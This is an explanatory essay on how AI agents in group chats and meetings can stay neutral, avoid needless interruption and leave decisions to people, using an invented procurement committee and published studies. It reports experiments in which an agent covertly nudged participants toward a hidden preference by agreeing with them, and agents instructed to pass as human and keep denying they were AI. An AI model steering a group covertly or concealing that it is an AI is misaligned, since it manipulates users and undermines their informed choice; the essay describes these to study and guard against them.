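# AI agents in group conversations: staying neutral, not interrupting and leaving decisions to people

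## The three norms and why groups make them hard

A group-facing agent is an AI system that reads a conversation among several people and can send messages or speak in it. Such agents are already on the market for work channels, meetings and group chats. Unlike a chatbot that only answers one user, a group-facing agent can also contribute when nobody has asked it to, and everything it contributes reaches the whole group. Each message or utterance it contributes is an intervention. Three norms for interventions sound uncontroversial but are hard to apply: the agent should stay neutral, avoid interrupting needlessly, and leave decisions to the people present.

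In an invented example, a committee of five people at a food company has to choose a packaging supplier by Friday from three candidates, Arden, Birch and Calder. Ruth, the operations director, chairs. Marek works in finance, Ines works in quality control, Tom runs the warehouse, and Joy is a junior buyer who joined last month. They discuss the choice in a shared work channel, where the company has placed an agent that has the three written quotes and may post without being asked. The company is the deployer, meaning it put the agent into the group and sets its instructions. The norms apply to this committee as follows.

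- *Neutrality*: the agent favours no member and no supplier. It gives Ruth's arguments no extra weight because she is the director, and it does not describe Birch more warmly than Calder. (A full definition has to separate how the agent acts from what its presence brings about.)
- *Non-interruption*: the agent adds a message only when the message is worth more to the committee than the attention and the turn it uses up.
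- *Human decision*: the five people choose the supplier. The agent may supply facts or help the discussion along, but it does not make the choice, and it does not steer members so hard that their vote is a formality.

The three norms have different origins, which is part of why they fit together badly. Neutrality comes from mediation and facilitation. A mediator helps people in a dispute find terms they can all accept, and a facilitator runs a meeting without joining the argument. People let them manage the discussion because neither has a stake in the outcome. The analogy to an AI agent is imperfect because parties to a mediation usually agree to the mediator, while people in a group conversation may not have chosen the agent.

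The norm of not interrupting comes from the study of conversation and from research on attention. The attention research found that poorly timed interventions disrupt people's thinking, as Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) note in *Jarvis*, their paper on an agent that speaks aloud in live meetings. The norm of leaving decisions to people comes from the ethics of autonomy, which holds that people should act on reasons they have weighed themselves. On this view, manipulating people may wrong them even when the outcome is good. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about agents built on large language models (LLMs), warning that a group may lean too heavily on the agent, disengage from the decision or agree too easily.

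### From one user to five

The norms are fairly easy to follow with one user, but all three become harder in the channel. If Marek privately asks an assistant to compare the quotes, he wants the answer, he can ignore it, and the assistant has no colleague to side against.

Marek wants the lowest bill and Ines wants the fewest defective boxes. If the agent replies with a table ranking the suppliers by price, it helps Marek but also argues his side against Ines. The agent can't simply "do what the user wants" here, because its five users want different things.

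The agent also no longer has a guaranteed turn. In a one-to-one chat, every message from the user is a cue to reply. Oh and colleagues point out that most speech agents still treat everything they hear this way, but on the committee most messages are for somebody else.

An agent's messages also take up more attention in a group. A message that takes twenty seconds to read uses twenty seconds of one user's time, but a hundred seconds in total across a committee of five. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), quote the small-group researcher Robert Bales, who argued that a member who speaks takes time and attention from all the others, and so exercises power over them for that long, whatever the content. Bales had human members in mind, but an agent's messages take up a group's time in the same way. The problem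 is worse in speech, because people can't skim a spoken intervention or leave it for later as they can a chat message, and it takes up time when someone else might have spoken.

Finally, the decision binds people who never addressed the agent, whereas a single user who follows bad advice has at least chosen to ask for it. Suppose Ruth asks the agent to rank the suppliers. Tom would not have asked and may distrust the ranking, but every voter can now see it, and he will be unloading the winning supplier's pallets for the next three years.

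### Taking turns and fixing mistakes

People take turns in conversation by following rules they could rarely state. Sacks and colleagues used recordings of ordinary talk to study how speakers with no agreed order still overwhelmingly talk one at a time, with little gap between turns. They proposed that people follow a short procedure at each point where a turn could end, which listeners can anticipate because the structure of a sentence becomes clear before it finishes. If the speaker has picked someone, say by asking Ines a question, then Ines has the right and the duty to speak. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on.

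The procedure allocates the floor, the right to speak next, which only one party can hold at a time in spoken conversation. Two people have little reason to compete for it, because a listener who lets a chance go by will be the next speaker anyway. With three or more people, a listener who waits may not get the next turn, so anyone who wants to speak has to start at the first opening, and turns come under pressure to get shorter. The next turn also tends to go to the person who spoke just before the current speaker. If it always did, one person would be left out of a conversation of three, and two out of a conversation of four.

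Both features are awkward for an agent. "First to start gets the turn" works among people with roughly similar reaction times, but software that prepares its reply while Ruth is still talking could take every open turn without breaking the rule. And if Marek answers the agent, the next turn tends to go back to the agent as the previous speaker, which leaves four people listening to the two of them talk.

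This may not fully apply to written channels, because Sacks and colleagues described spoken conversation. They also say that meetings and debates allocate turns differently. In a written channel, five people can type at once, so they compete for attention and for position on the screen. A new message can separate a question from its answer or push Joy's only message of the day out of view.

The same researchers then studied how people fix trouble in conversation, such as a slip, a forgotten name or a misheard word. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) calls this "repair" and reports that speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. This is largely because speakers get the first chance, either during their turn or just after it. Others rarely break in mid-turn to correct them, and often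 leave a short silence after the turn, which gives the speaker one more opportunity.

When others do step in, they mostly point out the problem and let the person who caused it fix it. In one recorded exchange, for example, Ken remarks that somebody likes the waiter over there. Al asks, "Wait-er?" Ken replies, "Waitress, sorry," and Al tells him that's better. Al evidently knew the right word but used his turn to let Ken supply it.

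People do correct other speakers, but usually in a softened form, such as "You mean narrow?", or as a joke. Schegloff and colleagues' explanation is that a listener who understood well enough to correct the speaker also understood well enough to carry on, so a confident correction sounds like disagreement. The apparent exception is adults talking to children, and perhaps to anyone still learning a subject. An agent that flatly corrects Marek's figures may therefore put a finance manager in the position of a pupil, even when the agent is right. This is an inference, as the study does not measure how much people mind being corrected. "Preference" in its title is a technical term for how conversation is organised, not a claim about what the speakers felt.

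For an agent in a group, it is useful to widen the original notion of self-repair to include any participant who fixes an error or fills a gap before the agent does. If Ines corrects Marek, Schegloff and colleagues would call that correction by another, but from the agent's side the group has repaired itself. Oh and colleagues use this wider sense when they make their agent wait a few turns for the participants to catch a mistake. The extension seems reasonable, but the recordings show people giving the speaker who made the mistake a chance to fix it, and they include no outsider like the agent. They do suggest how long to wait, since nearly all repairs began within three turns, counting the turn with the mistake. After three turns in a live conversation, probably nobody will bring the mistake up, but a count of turns means much less in a channel that Tom reads only at lunch.

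### What nobody mentions

Repair deals with mistakes in what people say, but groups also go wrong when relevant facts go unsaid. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the best option only if its members pool facts that each holds privately.

Suppose all five committee members know three points in Birch's favour: it has the lowest quote, the shortest delivery time, and box sizes that suit the existing machines. Each member also knows one point in Arden's favour that the others do not.

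| Member | What only this member knows about Arden |
|---|---|
| Ruth | It will hold reserve stock for the company |
| Marek | It accepts payment after ninety days |
| Ines | Its boxes have a very low defect rate |
| Tom | Its pallets fit the warehouse racks |
| Joy | It handled a recall well at her last employer |

Each member sees three facts that favor Birch and one that favors Arden. If every fact counts equally, each member prefers Birch, and an immediate vote is unanimous without anyone having been careless or dishonest. Yet the group's combined facts favor Arden five to three.

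Discussion mostly fails to solve this. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students in groups of four choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. On the full record, candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student read the full record, 83% of 18 groups chose A. The researchers then showed each student only two of A's eight good points, though each group as a whole still had every fact. Only 18% of 38 groups chose A, although the instructions had warned students that others in their group might know different things. In one version of the split, individual support for a weaker candidate rose from 61% to 75% during the discussion. The few groups that picked A had each started with at least two members who preferred A, so it is doubtful that discussion uncovered anything even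 in those groups.

Stasser and Titus offer two reasons. The first is largely probability. If each committee member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, independently of the others, a fact that all five know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A fact that only Joy knows comes up 30% of the time. The second is advocacy: people recall and argue for what supports the option they already favour, and since everybody starts out favouring Birch, they bring up what supports Birch. Even if Joy shares her fact, it may not change the others' minds. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier findings that people discount information that goes against their first preference and are more persuaded by information when someone else corroborates it, which nobody can do for a fact that only Joy knows.

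Other experiments have found the same failure. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had them all. "Best" has a narrow meaning in this research. For Stasser and Titus, it is the option that the group's combined information favours. That option need not turn out well, and a real committee may never learn which supplier would have.

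In an experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups of three strangers in a text chat agreed on the right job candidate 32.6% of the time without an agent and 56.5% of the time with one that summarised, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate. The agent did not know which candidate was right. This result is an argument against an agent that simply keeps quiet, but each of the agent's messages was also an intervention that took up the attention of everyone who read it.

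### One wrong price

On Wednesday afternoon Marek writes in the channel that Arden wants 64,000 euros a year. The agent has Arden's written quote on file, and it is for 46,000. Marek swapped two digits. Birch's price is 44,000 and Calder's is 51,000. Tom replies that this rules Arden out, while Ines is halfway through typing a message about Arden's defect rate.

If the agent posts the correct figure at once, Marek is corrected in front of his director before he has a chance to notice the slip himself. The talk also turns back to price just as Ines was about to add something that only she knows. The correction helps Arden, which goes from hopeless to within 2,000 euros of the cheapest supplier, and a member who prefers Birch could fairly say that the agent's message influenced the vote. The agent could also be wrong, because Marek may have heard a new price from Arden that morning.

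Suppose instead that the agent stays silent. The five people then decide for themselves without interruption, but they rely on a figure that is wrong by 18,000 euros. That hardly respects their judgment, because they would want to know about the error. Silence also treats the suppliers unevenly, since it leaves in place an error against Arden that the agent could have corrected. Ines may see that Arden is out of the running and delete her message, and then the group will never learn one of the five facts in Arden's favour.

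If the agent waits a few turns, it may not need to speak, because Marek might reread the quote or Joy might query the number. But each reply that relies on the 64,000 figure makes the eventual correction more disruptive, and if Ruth calls the vote in the next message, the committee will decide using the wrong price.

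## Choosing the agent's role and whose instructions it follows

How the agent should respond to Marek's wrong price depends first on the job the company gave it. A note-taker and an agent that argues about suppliers can both respect the three norms, but they would treat the 64,000 figure very differently. A deployer can choose from roughly six roles.

| Role | What it may say | Whom it serves | Norm it strains most |
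|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant on call | Answers to questions that members put to it | Whoever asks | Neutrality |
| Note-taker | A record of what members said and decided | Members and later readers of the record | Neutrality |
| Facilitator | Messages about how the discussion is going | The group as a whole | Non-interruption |
| Participant | Facts, arguments and recommendations on the choice itself | The group, or a goal the deployer sets | Human decision |
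| Proxy | Points that a member who is present gives it privately | The member who supplies the point | Neutrality |
| Delegate | What it judges an absent member would say | The absent member | Human decision |

An assistant on call never interrupts, because it stays silent until a member asks it something. It is weaker on neutrality, because it works for whoever asks, and Ruth and Marek may ask far more often than Joy. It also won't correct the wrong price, since nobody thinks to ask about a figure they believe.

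A note-taker hardly interrupts either, but it decides which of the day's messages go into the record that Ruth reads before the vote. If it records Arden's price as 64,000, it puts Marek's mistake into the minutes. If it writes 46,000, it changes what Marek said without telling anyone. It would do better to record both figures and the source of each.

A facilitator makes process interventions, which deal with how the group is discussing, such as summarizing or inviting a quiet member to speak. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most conversational agents for groups have this kind of role. A facilitator has to make most of these interventions unasked, which makes it harder to avoid interrupting. In the case of the wrong price, it could ask whether everybody is using the same figure for Arden and leave the correction to Marek, much as Al's "Wait-er?"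 left it to Ken. But the agent already has the quote on file, and some members may find a question it could answer itself more irritating than a plain correction.

A participant makes content interventions, which are about the matter under discussion. It can post the figure from the quote, but it can also argue for Arden, and five busy people may find it hard to keep the decision their own when the agent can answer every objection within seconds. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier agent for group chats, Koala, which offered constructive criticism when a group ran out of ideas. People found it helpful but disliked it when it dominated the discussion.

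A proxy and a delegate both speak for one person, but only a proxy does so while that person is present and can disown a badly worded sentence.

Deployers can combine these roles, and often should, but members need to know which roles the agent has. People who think the agent only takes minutes will not expect it to dispute a price.

### At the table, at the edge or in another room

How an interface presents an agent also affects how people treat it, even if the agent stays the same. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair held three video discussions of 12 to 15 minutes with a talking agent called Lisa, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The pairs played consultants advising a fictional high school on its pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. The researchers gave one member of each pair a strong preference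 on every topic and the other a flexible one. They also gave Lisa a preference and had it nudge the pair that way, without telling the participants.

Each pair used three set-ups, one per discussion:

- *Roundtable*: Lisa appeared at the table beside the two people. It could raise a virtual hand with an audible ping, or speak up after three seconds of silence.
- *Peripheral*: Lisa appeared smaller, at the edge of the screen. It heard everything but could only raise its hand, silently, until someone pressed a button to invite it to the table. The pair could send it back at any time.
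- *Breakout*: Lisa was absent from the shared call. Each person could visit it in a private room, where it had no access to the main discussion.

People felt free to ignore Lisa's raised hand but rarely did so for long. Even pairs who talked too quickly for Lisa to speak invited it to do so at the next lull. One participant said that during lulls they noticed Lisa sitting there and felt they ought to listen to it. Another thought of Lisa as a third coworker, and a third worried about what their partner would think if they were rude to it. They knew the software would not mind, so they were polite partly for the sake of the other person on the call.

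The peripheral set-up gave people more control, but they made little use of it. Most invited Lisa in sooner than they had meant to, mainly because they were curious about the raised hand, and most then left it at the table for the rest of the discussion, even when they were visibly frustrated. Removing it could also start an argument, so people may not use an off switch if others can see them do it. In one pair, a participant asked "Why'd you kick her out?" and the partner, who did not want Lisa there, replied that the participant could invite it anyway.

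Some of this pull came from Lisa's design. After two minutes without speaking, it raised its hand whether or not it had anything relevant to say, and people can't tell from a raised hand whether the contribution will be useful. A deployer can easily leave that feature out, but the politeness would probably remain, since it came from the participants.

Lisa's effect on fairness depended on whether both people could hear it. In the two shared set-ups, pairs challenged Lisa together, and when one person doubted it, the other often started questioning it too. Lisa tended to side with the person who had the strong preference, because that person's views dominated the conversation it was responding to. That person often noticed this and made room for the other. One participant worried that their partner would feel crowded out by "me and this AI thing".

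In the private rooms, people behaved more like opponents. In one pair, both members asked Lisa for help against each other, and one wanted an argument that would "destroy" the other's reasoning. People regularly brought back only the parts of Lisa's answers that suited them, and sometimes claimed its support when it had not given any. They also didn't notice that Lisa was steering them, because it did so by agreeing with them. When one participant asked about cooking as a way to build kinship, Lisa praised the idea and suggested that students trace where each spice came from. This moved the plan towards the global systems theme that the researchers had told Lisa to promote.

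Participants with strong preferences reported watching for Lisa's errors more in the peripheral set-up than in the breakout one. But people's ratings of how much Lisa had influenced the final decision did not differ significantly across the three set-ups. With 18 pairs, this is weak evidence of no difference, but it suggests that a deployer should not rely on asking members whether the agent swayed them. More participants ranked the peripheral set-up first overall than either of the others.

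The study tested pairs, so its results may not apply to a committee of five. A larger group might challenge an agent more readily, or each member might leave that to somebody else. The set-ups also changed Lisa's visibility and the participants' control at the same time, so we can't tell from the results which one mattered. Even so, they support keeping the committee's agent at the edge, with a cue that appears only when the agent has something relevant. In a written channel, the cue could be a one-line notice that any member can open or ignore.

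### Speaking for a member

Still, one good argument for private access is that some people will not say certain things in front of everyone. Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, built a proxy for them called SecondVoice. People sit around a real table wearing mixed-reality headsets, and all see a virtual character, Bob, sitting with them. Someone reluctant to raise a point opens a private menu and chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest. They then pick a topic and confirm one of three draft points the software offers. The software rewords the point to fit the conversation and waits for a pause of 1.2 seconds. Bob then raises a hand and makes the remark without naming the person it came from.

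Four groups of four students did two tasks, one with Bob and one with an anonymous text board. Eight of the 16 students said they had used Bob for something they did not say aloud, and three said the same of the board, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.0625). Bob spoke 13 times, on behalf of only five people. Three of those remarks led to exchanges among several speakers, while the researchers saw nothing comparable after the six posts on the board. One participant said that people could easily overlook a post but not Bob. Bob differed from the board in voice, body, timing and method of input, so it isn't clear which of these helped.

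Speaking through Bob also had drawbacks. One participant worried that somebody else would take credit for a good idea. Another complained that Bob raised his hand after the group had already decided. Once, the software stretched a third participant's point into a longer claim, which that participant marked as only partly correct, and the system had no way to retract it in public. A fourth felt uncomfortable when the others brushed aside Bob's remark, because it was the participant's own opinion.

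A proxy can also make one person's opinion seem to be shared by two people. One participant said aloud that a certain candidate looked ideal and then had Bob agree. Shen and colleagues warn that repeated proxy remarks could hide whether several people hold a view or one person keeps repeating it. They report seeing no such use, but this episode comes close. In a committee of five, one extra voice in favour of Birch could make it look as if a majority is forming.

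If Joy, who is new and junior, used a proxy to mention how well Arden handled a recall at her last employer, the remark would identify her, because nobody else on the committee has worked there. Of the 14 participants whom the researchers asked, 13 did not report working out who was behind one of Bob's remarks, and the other inferred it from who was silent while Bob spoke. A fact that only one person could know reveals much more about its source than silence does. If the proxy leaves out the employer to protect Joy, the others hear an unsupported claim in Arden's favour and have nobody to question about it. Hidden-profile tasks depend on this kind of fact, so a proxy is least able to hide who contributed the information the group most needs.

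A delegate goes further than Bob. Shen and colleagues describe Dittos, a system whose agents attend meetings in a user's place, with the user's appearance and voice. If Tom sent a delegate to Friday's meeting, it would have to guess whether he would accept awkward pallets in return for a lower price, and the others might take its guess as his consent. A safer delegate would pass on what Tom had written and admit that it couldn't answer anything else. (The section on measuring interruption covers how delegates fail in meetings.)

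### Whose instructions count

Every role leaves open what the agent should do when two people want different things from it. The companies that make the underlying models publish rules for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" for instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which helps determine which one applies. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, and human agency is now one of its five central values, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements.

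*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, sets out a similar order. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users. Operators are the businesses or individuals who build a product on the model, so the deployer will often be an operator. Claude acts on behalf of all three, which are called its "principals". Other people in the conversation may be non-principals. If Claude negotiates for somebody, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent their interests.

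Rankings of this kind help when the company and Marek disagree, but are little help when Marek and Ines do, because both are users. Following the latest instruction works when one person changes their mind, but in a group it gives control to whoever types last. Following the most senior member favours Ruth. The deployer therefore has to write a rule. Anthropic lets operators widen or narrow what users may change, and a deployer could build on that by giving members authority over different things. Ruth, as chair, could set the agenda and the deadline without gaining any say over how the agent describes Birch.

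#### The deployer against the members

Suppose the company tells the committee's agent not to discuss its contracts with other customers. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which an airline tells its customer-service agent not to discuss the weather. A new employee would assume there was a business reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays, and would say they couldn't discuss it if a customer asked. The committee's agent can likewise assume the company has a reason and tell members that it can't discuss those contracts.

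An instruction to promote Calder is different because the members would think the agent was neutral, and the Lisa study suggests that they might not notice its advocacy. If head office prefers Calder, it should tell the committee so in its own name. A workable rule is that the deployer may limit the agent's job but may not give it a hidden preference between the options. The simplest safeguard is to post the agent's instructions in the channel. Anthropic tells Claude to assume by default that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions.

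#### The person who added the agent against the rest

The company added the committee's agent, but in many group chats one member adds the agent and writes its instructions. If Marek had done this, he would be both operator and user, and the agent might treat the other four members as non-principals. It would then be polite and honest with them but act as his delegate, however it was labeled. To prevent this, the instructions should name all five members as users of equal standing and give no extra authority to the one who added the agent.

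The other four also need a way to quieten the agent. The pairs in the Lisa study often gave in to avoid friction, so requiring members to agree before removing the agent would favour whoever wanted to keep it. Johnson and colleagues recommend signals that let people show, without social penalty, that they don't want to engage with an agent. The committee could let any member pause the agent without giving a reason. But then Marek, if he preferred Birch, could pause it just before it corrected Arden's price. So the pause should stop only unprompted interventions, and the others should still be able to ask the agent questions.

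#### A private request against the group's interest

Marek might also message the agent privately and ask for the strongest case against Arden. Refusing would do little to protect Arden, since Marek could get that case from any chatbot, but it would spare Ines and Tom from wondering whom the shared agent had been coaching. As another remedy, Johnson and colleagues suggest showing the group some trace of private exchanges. This would discourage requests like Marek's, but it would also discourage Joy from asking what a payment term means.

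It seems better for the agent to answer private questions about facts but refuse to write one side's case. A question like "What are Arden's weaknesses?" could be a request for facts or for help arguing against Arden. The agent can give every member who asks such a question the same answer, covering all three suppliers.

Secrets are harder to handle. Suppose Tom tells the agent in private that his brother-in-law runs sales at Birch. If the agent posts this, people will probably stop confiding in it. If it keeps quiet and continues to help Tom, it helps him hide something the other four members would want to know. The agent could urge Tom to tell Ruth and decline to discuss Birch with him privately until he does. The committee still won't know if Tom says nothing, so members should be aware of this limit before they rely on the agent to protect them.

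### Saying that it is an AI

None of these arrangements work unless people know which messages come from the agent, and people are bad at telling from the text alone. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into online groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents. The researchers gave the agents ordinary names such as Kevin and instructed them to write casually, make occasional slips and keep acting human if anyone asked what they were. They told participants about the agents only at the end of the study.

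Participants labelled 32% of the agents and 28% of the humans as AI, which was statistically no better than chance. They suspected teammates who replied quickly, although reply speed did not reliably separate the agent from the humans in groups of two people and one agent. A statistical model that used features of the text, such as word choice, picked out the agent in about 95% of those groups. Participants' trust depended partly on how agreeable the agent was. On a seven-point trust scale, agents told to be supportive scored 5.57, humans scored 5.47 and agents told to disagree scored 4.87.

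So an undisclosed agent that supports Birch could earn about as much trust as a colleague, and members would count its support as another person's opinion. The experiment had no groups that knew about the agents, so it can't show how much difference disclosure would have made. Its participants were also recruited from an online panel, whereas members of a real committee know who works at the company and would soon notice an invented sixth colleague. The more likely problem there is an agent that posts from a member's own account, so that Ines thinks Marek wrote the agent's messages.

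The law may also require disclosure. The 2024 text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. They must learn this by their first interaction with the system, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The 2024 text applies this duty from August 2, 2026, but amendments can change both the wording and the date, so a deployer should check the consolidated version.

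A single notice on the first day would still be poor practice in a channel that people join later, as Joy did. Every message from the agent should carry a label. The label should also link to the agent's instructions, because Ines learns very little from "this is an AI" if she doesn't know who wrote those instructions.

### A role statement for the committee

The committee needs an agent that can catch a wrong price without becoming a sixth voter. A facilitator that also answers questions comes closest, with one narrow power over content: it may point out a figure that conflicts with a supplier's written documents. The company could pin this statement to the top of the channel:

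> This account is an AI agent that the company put here to help the five of you choose a packaging supplier. You can read its full instructions below. The company has given it no other instructions and no preference between the suppliers. It works for all five of you equally. Ruth can set the agenda and the deadline, but she has no more say than anyone else over what the agent tells you about a supplier. It answers questions from any member. Without a request, it may only help the discussion along, for instance by listing open questions or inviting facts that nobody has mentioned yet, and point out a figure that differs from a supplier's written documents. It does not recommend a supplier, argue for one or vote. You can ask it factual questions in private, and it will give every member the same answer. It will not write a private case for or against a supplier, speak on a member's behalf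 or repeat what you tell it in private. If you tell it about a conflict of interest, it will ask you to tell Ruth, and it will not discuss that supplier with you privately until you have. Any member can pause its unprompted messages without giving a reason, and the rest of you can still ask it questions. It does not contact suppliers or commit the company to anything unless the committee has confirmed that step.

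## Defining neutrality for an agent in a group

Under the role statement, the agent works for all five members equally and has no preference between the suppliers, but nobody can check either promise as written. When the agent points out that Arden's quote is 46,000 euros, not 64,000, Marek can call that neutral because the agent would do the same for any supplier, or partisan because Arden gains from it. The deployer also has to say what the agent should be neutral about, because there are at least five possibilities.

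| Neutral about | What the committee's agent does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Handles Ruth's and Joy's messages in the same way | It reports Ruth's argument in full and Joy's in a phrase |
| Options | Describes all three suppliers in the same terms | It writes that Birch costs "only" 44,000 euros |
| Contested values | Leaves members to decide how much a lower defect rate is worth | It calls price the main issue |
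| Disputed facts | Reports both accounts when Tom and Ines disagree about whether Calder once delivered late and no record settles it | It repeats only Tom's account |
| Interests of its maker and deployer | Gives them no weight in what it tells members | It favours Calder because Calder is a customer of its maker |

The agent should leave questions of value to the members, such as how much extra the company should pay for fewer defective boxes, because no document can settle them. What Arden charges is a question of fact, and a written quote settles it, at least until a newer one arrives, so the agent has no reason to present 46,000 and 64,000 as two points of view. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly applies its definition of neutrality to questions such as whether to tax carbon, but not to whether the climate is changing. Many remarks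 mix fact and value. If Marek says Arden is too expensive, the agent can supply the price, but the committee has to decide what counts as too much.

Being neutral in one respect can also make the agent less neutral in another. If it gives each of five members the same space in a summary and four of them like Arden, Arden gets four fifths of the summary.

### Equal treatment and equal effect

Political philosophers have long argued over what it means for a state to be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. One common answer concerns the state's reasons for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a version, called neutrality of justification, in which the state may not justify its actions by appealing to ideas of the good that reasonable people dispute. The entry counts John Rawls among the main defenders of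 neutrality.

Joseph Raz used a stricter notion that depends on effects. As Iwasa explains it in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), someone is neutral between two parties only if they help or hinder both equally, and do so for the sake of that equality. Hardly anyone thinks a state should aim for neutrality of effect. Tahzib's *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* (2019) summarises the usual objection that every law helps some ways of life more than others, so no state could be neutral in this sense. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), following Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), gives the example of basic freedoms, which make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to survive because people can leave them.

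Patten also thinks that looking only at reasons would count too many policies as neutral. Suppose a government makes the majority's religion official because this will strengthen the state's authority. Its reason involves no judgment about whether the religion is true, but the policy plainly favours that religion. An agent could go wrong in the same way if it opened every summary with the most discussed supplier to save busy readers time. Birch might then come first every day, even though the agent wasn't trying to favour it.

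Patten therefore proposes comparing what the state gives each side. If a town lets any group book a field for any team sport, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. For an agent, equal treatment in this sense means applying the same rule to every person and option, while equal effect would mean that its presence favours none of them.

No agent can guarantee both equal treatment and equal effect, because equal treatment has an equal effect only when members' errors happen to balance, and the agent doesn't control that. Suppose members misquote the prices of two suppliers three times in a week, twice to Arden's disadvantage and once to Birch's. An agent that corrects every misquoted price helps Arden twice and Birch once. To help them equally, it would have to leave one of the errors about Arden uncorrected or do Birch an extra favour,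 and either would mean applying a different rule to each supplier.

Judging whether an action affects both sides equally also requires a baseline. Raz's example is Uruguay, which had no trade with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. If Uruguay could have supplied something that only one side lacked, starting to supply it would have looked like taking sides. But doing nothing would also have been taking sides if withholding help counts as a hindrance. Marek's wrong price raises the same problem. Correcting it helps Arden if the baseline is the discussion that would have happened without the agent, but staying silent hurts Arden if the baseline is a discussion based on the right price.

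In a reply to Raz that Iwasa discusses, Wojciech Sadurski suggests judging neutrality by what the parties could rationally expect from the outsider. Iwasa objects that expectations vary with people's assumptions. That is a serious problem for a state, but a deployer can largely avoid it by announcing what the agent will do before anyone knows whom it will help. For example, if the members know from the start that the agent checks prices, they can all expect a price check.

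A deployer should therefore require equal treatment, and treat unequal effects as a reason to check the rules for faults. But applying the same rule to everyone is not quite enough. "Always recommend the cheapest supplier" applies to all three suppliers and favours Birch every time. The company's reason for adopting a rule must not depend on which supplier it helps, and ideally the company should set the rules before the quotes arrive.

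### What mediators have to do

Mediators face many of the same problems. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, defines impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". Mediators who cannot be impartial must decline the case, or withdraw if the problem appears later. They must also avoid conduct that merely looks partial, and should not favour a participant because of their background, beliefs or performance in the session.

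The standards also require self-determination, which means that the parties make voluntary, informed choices about both the process and the outcome. A mediator may not undermine this to raise their settlement rate or because of outside pressure. Mediators must look into possible conflicts of interest and disclose any they find. They may then continue if every party agrees, but some conflicts are so serious that they must withdraw anyway.

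Much of this applies to software. The rule about performance matters because Lisa, the agent in the video-call study, tended to side with whoever dominated the conversation. The equivalent of a settlement rate is the number of decisions the agent helps close on time. If the company judges the agent by that number, whoever tunes the agent has a reason to let it hurry the committee.

People have to take over other duties from the agent. A mediator withdraws after noticing their own bias, but a deployer can't count on software to notice its own, so outsiders have to look for it, for instance by swapping names in a transcript. The agent also can't be expected to know whether its maker sells to Calder, so the company has to find out and tell the committee. Asking for the members' agreement is weaker protection here too, because employees may not feel free to refuse a tool their employer installed.

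Neutrality also matters more in the committee than in a mediation, because four members can outvote the fifth. A party to a mediation can refuse the deal, but if the agent leans slightly against Marek's view, he can't protect himself by withholding his consent.

### Three hard cases

#### Four members against one

Suppose that by Thursday four members favour Arden and Marek favours Birch. Ruth asks the agent to summarise the discussion before the vote. Should the summary give the two views equal space, or space in proportion to their support?

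Splitting the summary equally could make one person's opinion look like half the committee's. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn of "both-sidesism", in which presenting opposing views equally makes a less credible one look as valid as the other. The agent might also have to pad Marek's case to fill its half. On the other hand, the vote already counts supporters, so a summary that gives more space to the view with more supporters gives the majority the same advantage twice. The hidden-profile experiments also show that a majority can form just because everyone knows the same few facts.

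The best evidence for equal space comes from national politics. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, and converted their approval to a scale from 0 to 1. They define a neutral answer using each side's average approval, s₁ and s₂. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining answers, known as the Pareto frontier, they pick the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|.

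Answers that gave each side one short paragraph received approval scores of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one. People gave about 0.75 to answers that argued only for their own side, so balance lowered approval only slightly on average. The balanced answer was the most neutral by this measure on 60% of the issues, compared with 15% for the next best type of answer. The drop in approval was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

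These participants rated answers alone, and none of them had to work with the other side afterwards. The measure also gives odd results in a group of five, because Marek counts as much as the other four together. Suppose two draft summaries are both on the frontier. The four rate the first 0.9 and Marek rates it 0.3, while all five rate the second 0.7. The second scores higher on the measure, although the first has the higher average across the five people, at 0.78. Marek could also give every draft a low rating until he got one he liked. Stray and colleagues allow for approval in proportion to each side's size instead, but the members' ratings would still be a poor rule for writing the summary and are more useful as a check on it.

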